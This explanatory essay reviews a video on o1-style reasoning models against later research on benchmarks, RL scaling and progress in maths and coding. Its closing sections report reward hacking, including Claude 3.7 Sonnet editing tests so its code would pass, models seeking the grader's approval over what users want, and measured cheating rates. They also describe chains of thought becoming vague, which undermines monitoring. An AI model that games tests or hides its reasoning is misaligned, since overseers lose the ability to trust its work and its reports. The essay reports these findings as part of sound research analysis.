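ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. A system has to explore, work out the goal and how the game works, and then plan its moves. The best scores depend on how ARC Prize connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while a setup adapted to OpenAI's models also preserves their hidden reasoning between moves. GPT-6 Astra, tested in September 2026, scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% comes from the adapted setup, and Mowshowitz's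 *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the standard one.

Extra thinking helped GPT-6 Astra mostly when it had to rebuild its picture of the game from notes. Raising its reasoning effort from medium to the maximum lifted its score from 38.6% to 62.7% in the standard setup, but only from 98.4% to 98.6% in the adapted setup. ARC Prize observed that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

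These scores are strong evidence against the claim that models like o1 must fail outside their training data. The labs may have trained on many similar puzzles and games, which would be what Philip calls expanding the library, but a model that has practised other games still has to work out the rules of this one. Philip allows for this in the same video when he says that o1 may combine familiar reasoning steps in ways that people haven't. If new combinations count as being in the library, then so does much of what people call original reasoning, and the warning about missing books rules out much less than it seems to.

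### When the model does not see the problem

Models that solve these puzzles still make mistakes that few people would make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and close variants of a question.

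Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. A likely reason is that a chain of thought can work only with what the model has taken from the image. If the model misses the steam above a mug, recounting the mugs more carefully will give the same wrong number.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly in an initial trial, so the exam concentrates on known weaknesses. The 73% also depends on how many of the questions involve pictures. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 image questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in models, on tasks from reading text in a picture to tracking objects.

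Neither of Philip's explanations quite covers perception. The counting takes few steps, and the training data may contain millions of pictures of mugs. He came closest to explaining it when he said that nobody had built a foundation model for the physical world, meaning a general model of how it looks and behaves. But SimpleBench describes its scenes in words, so o1-preview's mistakes there were not errors of visual perception.

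### New reasoning or better retrieval

Philip thinks o1 retrieves "reasoning programs" from its training data more reliably than earlier models did. He says in his first-reaction video that it is not really reasoning from first principles. Researchers have since tested a version of this claim on open models by comparing a base model (one that has learned only to predict text) with the same model after reinforcement learning.

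In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave base models and versions trained with reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models were well ahead with one attempt, but the base models caught up when given many. For example, a base model that solves a problem only one time in 100 has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training mainly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions the base model could already reach.

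Their measure counts lucky guesses as successes, though. With the AIME's 1,000 possible answers, 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A base model whose answers vary more has more chances to guess correctly.

Other researchers found cases where training did seem to add something. *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the base model failed to solve however many attempts it had. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan et al., 2025) found that a model rewarded for combining two known operations could go on to combine more than two. This is evidence that training can build new skills from old ones, which is closer to what ARC Prize credited o3 with than to retrieving existing ones.

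*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) examined where in a solution the improvement comes from. The study mainly used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% with one attempt per problem. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' first choices for the next word or word fragment differed.

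The trained model supplied about 4% of the text, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, a rise equal to 90.5% of the gain from training. Its influence was larger than the 4% suggests, because the base model continued from each word it supplied. The solutions became almost twice as long as the base model's. In one, the trained model inserted "Wait" after a total, and a check for double counting followed.

A fixed rule could not reproduce the effect. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of the gain. But when the researchers forced it to write "Wait" at set points, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Most of the borrowed words were ordinary, and the gain depended on choosing the right word at the right place.

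This result partly supports Philip's account. The base model could already write nearly everything in a good solution, so training had not taught it mathematics from scratch. But it would not usually have made the decisive choices, and "retrieval" is a poor description of stopping to check at the right moment.

The study also weakens the argument from repeated attempts. With 256 attempts, the base and trained models solved almost the same share of problems, 61.6% and 61.4%, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But the combination of the two solved 67.5%. The trained model's choices were therefore more useful than its own results suggested, perhaps because training had also made its solutions less varied. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that training created reasoning the base model could never produce. The lead they reported over the base model was also within the margin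 of error, and both the model and its training run were tiny compared with o1 and its training.

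## Where the video said the method would lead

Philip mainly predicts that models trained like o1 will keep improving wherever their answers can be graded. He bases this partly on OpenAI's two graphs of o1's AIME accuracy, one against train-time compute and the other against test-time compute. He says neither appears to be "leveling off anytime soon".

### What the two curves cost

Both graphs show compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. Points on a straight line in such a graph follow

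accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where b is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase. If b is 10 and a lab starts with 1 unit of compute, the first 10 points cost 9 more units, the next 10 cost 90 and the next 10 cost 900. The line doesn't level off, but each gain costs ten times as much as the one before.

Repeated attempts at the AIME show a similar pattern. OpenAI reports that o1 scored 74% (11.1 of 15 problems) with one attempt per problem, 83% (12.5) with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% (13.9) when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. The score rose about 1.5 points per doubling from 1 attempt to 64, which is six doublings, and about 2.5 points per doubling over the roughly four from 64 to 1,000. But OpenAI also replaced voting with the scoring function in the second step, so the extra attempts may not explain the faster rise.

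The early version of o3 similarly needed much more compute to improve its score on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC Prize raised the number of attempts per puzzle from 6 to 1,024, which took 172 times the compute and raised the score by 11.8 points to 87.5%, or about 1.6 points per doubling of compute. The estimated cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560, compared with about $5 for a person. At that rate, gaining the last 12.5 points would take about 230 times more compute and cost more than $1 million per puzzle. Labs instead passed 98% by building better models.

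In Signal to Noise, Philip concedes the point about the axis but replies that test-time compute seems to grow tenfold every year. His forecast of steady gains therefore requires budgets, or the efficiency of models and chips, to keep multiplying.

### How far reinforcement learning scales

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord, of the University of Oxford, estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that matching the gain from 100 times more test-time compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A factor of 100 is two tenfold steps and 10,000 is four, so b is about half as large for training. Ord argues that labs could afford such increases only because they started with very little reinforcement learning, and that most future gains from this method will require longer and more expensive answers.

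*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, only 3.75% of its pre-training compute, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. From R1-Zero's starting point, a 27-fold increase would make reinforcement learning use as much compute as pre-training. Another tenfold increase would multiply total training compute by more than five.

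Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues, in reply to Ord, that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. A gain that requires very long answers this year may require much shorter ones next year.

Khatri and colleagues also tested whether the training curve stays straight. In more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, they found that an S-curve described the results well:

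R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of training compute, R₀ is the starting share and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model has made 91% of the gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. The curve looks almost straight around its middle, then flattens.

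The ceiling depended on the method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A lab whose curve is flattening can therefore start a new one by changing its method, which is a better reason for optimism than the shape of any single curve.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the straight line with the S-curve. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued training to step 350. Over the first 200 steps, the line and the curve were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The scores of a model trained on mathematics and programming began to level off, and the line increasingly overestimated them. Predictions were also less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.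 Philip described o1's graphs fairly, but graphs like these can't show how far a trend will continue.

### Progress from pre-training

Much of the progress in the following year came from the kind of training he described. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, explains that pre-training loss, the average penalty a model receives for its predictions of text, does not depend on later reinforcement learning. It can therefore be used to roughly separate the effects of the two kinds of training. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on his post, gives the scores he cites on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the lower loss.

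Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pre-training. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models arrived. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

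Progress in pre-training then sped up too. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the acceleration for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and roughly seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, after February 2026.

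The cause is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied its accumulated research all at once, which would make the jump partly a one-off. Mowshowitz relays Ord's worry that the shape of the graph reflects how OpenAI measured the loss, but doubts it.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same pre-training loss, newer models still improved about half as fast as the leading open models did overall, which leaves about half of the progress unexplained by pre-training loss. That half includes every advance after pre-training, and Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed models such as OpenAI's. Still, the result suggests that a model's success in late 2026 is weaker evidence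 for Philip's forecast than o1's success was in 2024.

### Chess, programming and mathematics

Philip supports the forecast with a comparison to chess. Noam Brown had said that OpenAI's results in Codeforces programming contests were starting to resemble the trajectory of chess programs. Philip gives the example of Stockfish, a leading chess program that first judged positions using rules written by people. In July 2023 its developers removed those rules and relied on a neural network. He suggests that language models may likewise develop reasoning that people couldn't have devised, as long as there is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

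The date is right, but Stockfish is a poor example. It was already far stronger than any human player when it still used the hand-written rules. Its developers had added a neural network in 2020 and at first trained it on scores from the older Stockfish, so the network learned from the hand-written rules it later replaced. DeepMind's AlphaZero fits the argument better because it learned chess by playing against itself, knowing only the rules.

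Chess also has an automatic and perfect grader, since the rules determine who has won. Programming contests come close because a computer can run each solution against tests. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 50 submissions per problem, chosen partly by running tests, it scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile. Choosing submissions at random would have scored about 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. The model could already write much better solutions than its official score reflected, but OpenAI's selection method couldn't reliably find them.

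Progress in programming then followed the chess pattern. On Codeforces, GPT-4o was rated 808, o1 1,673 and the specially trained version 1,807, better than 93% of human competitors. A year later, as The Decoder reported, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC, the leading university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11.

AI progressed in mathematics faster than some of the people working on it expected. In a 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's Alex Wei estimated that a research problem takes a strong mathematician about 1,500 hours, a thousand times as long as an olympiad problem. He considered the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each, "still very far away". In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had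 solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in 88 hours, with a computer-checked proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November, also with the help of AI.

These results strongly support the forecast that models will keep improving where a computer can check the answer. They are less clear evidence of reasoning that people couldn't have devised. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

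Cheng and colleagues looked for new approaches in a much smaller model. They compared its solutions to 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts per question. Training reduced the average number of approaches per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But in 12.7% of its attempts, the trained model used an approach that the original model had not tried on that question. On one programming problem, the original model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model used a faster method, binary search, in 11 of 16 attempts. Binary search is a textbook technique, so the model had learned when to use a known idea. The original model might also have tried binary search if given more attempts.

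### Fields without clear right answers

Philip acknowledges that the forecast has a limit, because a lab has nothing to reward when there are no clearly correct answers. OpenAI's comparison of o1-preview with GPT-4o fits this well. Human judges preferred o1-preview for checkable work but GPT-4o for personal writing, which Philip calls a "regress".

A lab can get around the limit by training a model to act as the grader, but this can lead to reward hacking. R1's last round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used a grader trained on preferences only in the final 400. With longer use, the grader's scores kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming.

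Other labs gave the grader more specific instructions. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes how a second model can score an answer against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. OpenAI used this method to teach models when to refuse harmful requests, and to train Deep Research, its tool for writing research reports. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers, more than 260 physicians helped write the rubrics. Alibaba trained its Qwen-3 model in over 20 fields, using model judges where there was no reference answer.

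A rubric replaces one vague judgement with many smaller ones. A model can check whether a reply to someone with chest pain advises urgent care more reliably than it can decide whether the reply is good. But a rubric covers only what its writers thought of, so a poem can meet every item and still be dull.

OpenAI's result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was a middle case, because the problems require full proofs, which a program can't check by comparing one final number. Wei said in the Sequoia Capital interview that progress on such hard-to-verify tasks first excited the team. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language instead of a formal language that a computer can check, and three former medallists, who agreed on every proof, gave it a gold-medal score. It answered "no answer" to the problem it could not solve, a small exception to Philip's view that such models almost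 never admit ignorance.

The result shows that models can improve without an answer key, but a proof is still either valid or not. Personal writing is harder because good readers disagree, and training on their approval creates another problem. Patel and AJ partly blame OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning on user preferences for GPT-4o's sycophancy, its habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. The users gave honest feedback, but they often preferred being told they were right, and training reinforced those responses. Philip was therefore too strict in treating the lack of clear answers as a barrier, but he was right that it makes the method much less dependable.

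### The warning about creative solutions

Philip also plays a clip of Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever warns that reinforcement learning is creative and can find solutions that people might not understand at all. He adds that careless use of it in the real world could make the antics of Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023, seem "very modest".

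Patel and AJ describe an older robotics experiment that shows how this can happen. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without any stacking. Language models have found similar shortcuts. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not make its code pass tests, it sometimes edited the tests.

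In these cases the reward was badly designed. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI asked whether training also teaches a model to care about the grader itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), they took versions of o3 from successive stages of one training run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. A model that tries to please its grader may look for loopholes in every task, not just find one in a single task.

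Gray Swan, a security company, measured how often finished models cheat. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, from December 2026, covers 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. This range suggests that modern training need not lead to frequent cheating. Patel and AJ report that Anthropic greatly reduced cheating in Claude 4 by improving its training tasks, clarifying the rewards and monitoring the model.

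Still, labs have to repeat that work for every task they add. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings where a model acts and receives rewards) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Sutskever's warning has held up well, though most of the documented shortcuts are easy to understand once people find them.

### The warning about unreadable reasoning

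Another warning comes from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that a model's thoughts don't need to be legible to people. Philip explains that if training rewards only the right answer, a model may combine languages or invent its own.

R1-Zero soon did the first of these, mixing English and Chinese within one chain of thought. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. That drop supports Karpathy's point, because the mixed chains had been better for getting answers. OpenAI's olympiad model also wrote proofs in a style that Wei called "a little atrocious", but the team had made little effort to keep them readable, and ChatGPT could rewrite them more clearly.

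Evidence from 2026 shows a less dramatic problem than a private language. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to identify the strategy in thousands of chains of thought from before and after training, which would hardly have worked if training had made them unreadable. But Yu and colleagues found that on some puzzles the chains became vague or stopped affecting the answer. A person can read such a chain and still not learn how the model got its answer, which matters for OpenAI's plan to monitor models by reading their chains of thought.

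### Video models, rivals and general intelligence

Philip expected the method to spread to video. A model like OpenAI's Sora could make several predictions of what happens next in a scene, then train on the correct ones. Models have since started to reason with images. For example, o3 can zoom in on a picture, work through what it sees and run calculations. For video, Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) that Veo 3 could solve simple mazes by generating the frames of a solution. But they attribute this ability to large-scale training on video, not rewards for correct predictions, so the result supports Philip's forecast of the ability more than his explanation of how models would gain it.

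His forecast about rivals was more accurate. He thought OpenAI was well ahead but that Google or Anthropic could catch up. According to Epoch AI, o1 led its index of model capabilities for only a little over three months, while GPT-4 had led for about a year. DeepSeek, which the video doesn't mention, followed with R1 in January 2025. A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suggests that the same kind of training caused both.

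Philip also repeated his 2023 view that the approach was "in no way yet a solution for AGI" (artificial general intelligence) because the world was too complex for it. He was right about o1. Patel and AJ were more hopeful in 2025, writing that reinforcement learning could be the last paradigm needed. Pachocki gives reinforcement learning a smaller role in his November 2026 post, where he argues that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict very large amounts of data. Philip had called that objective "not overly useful".
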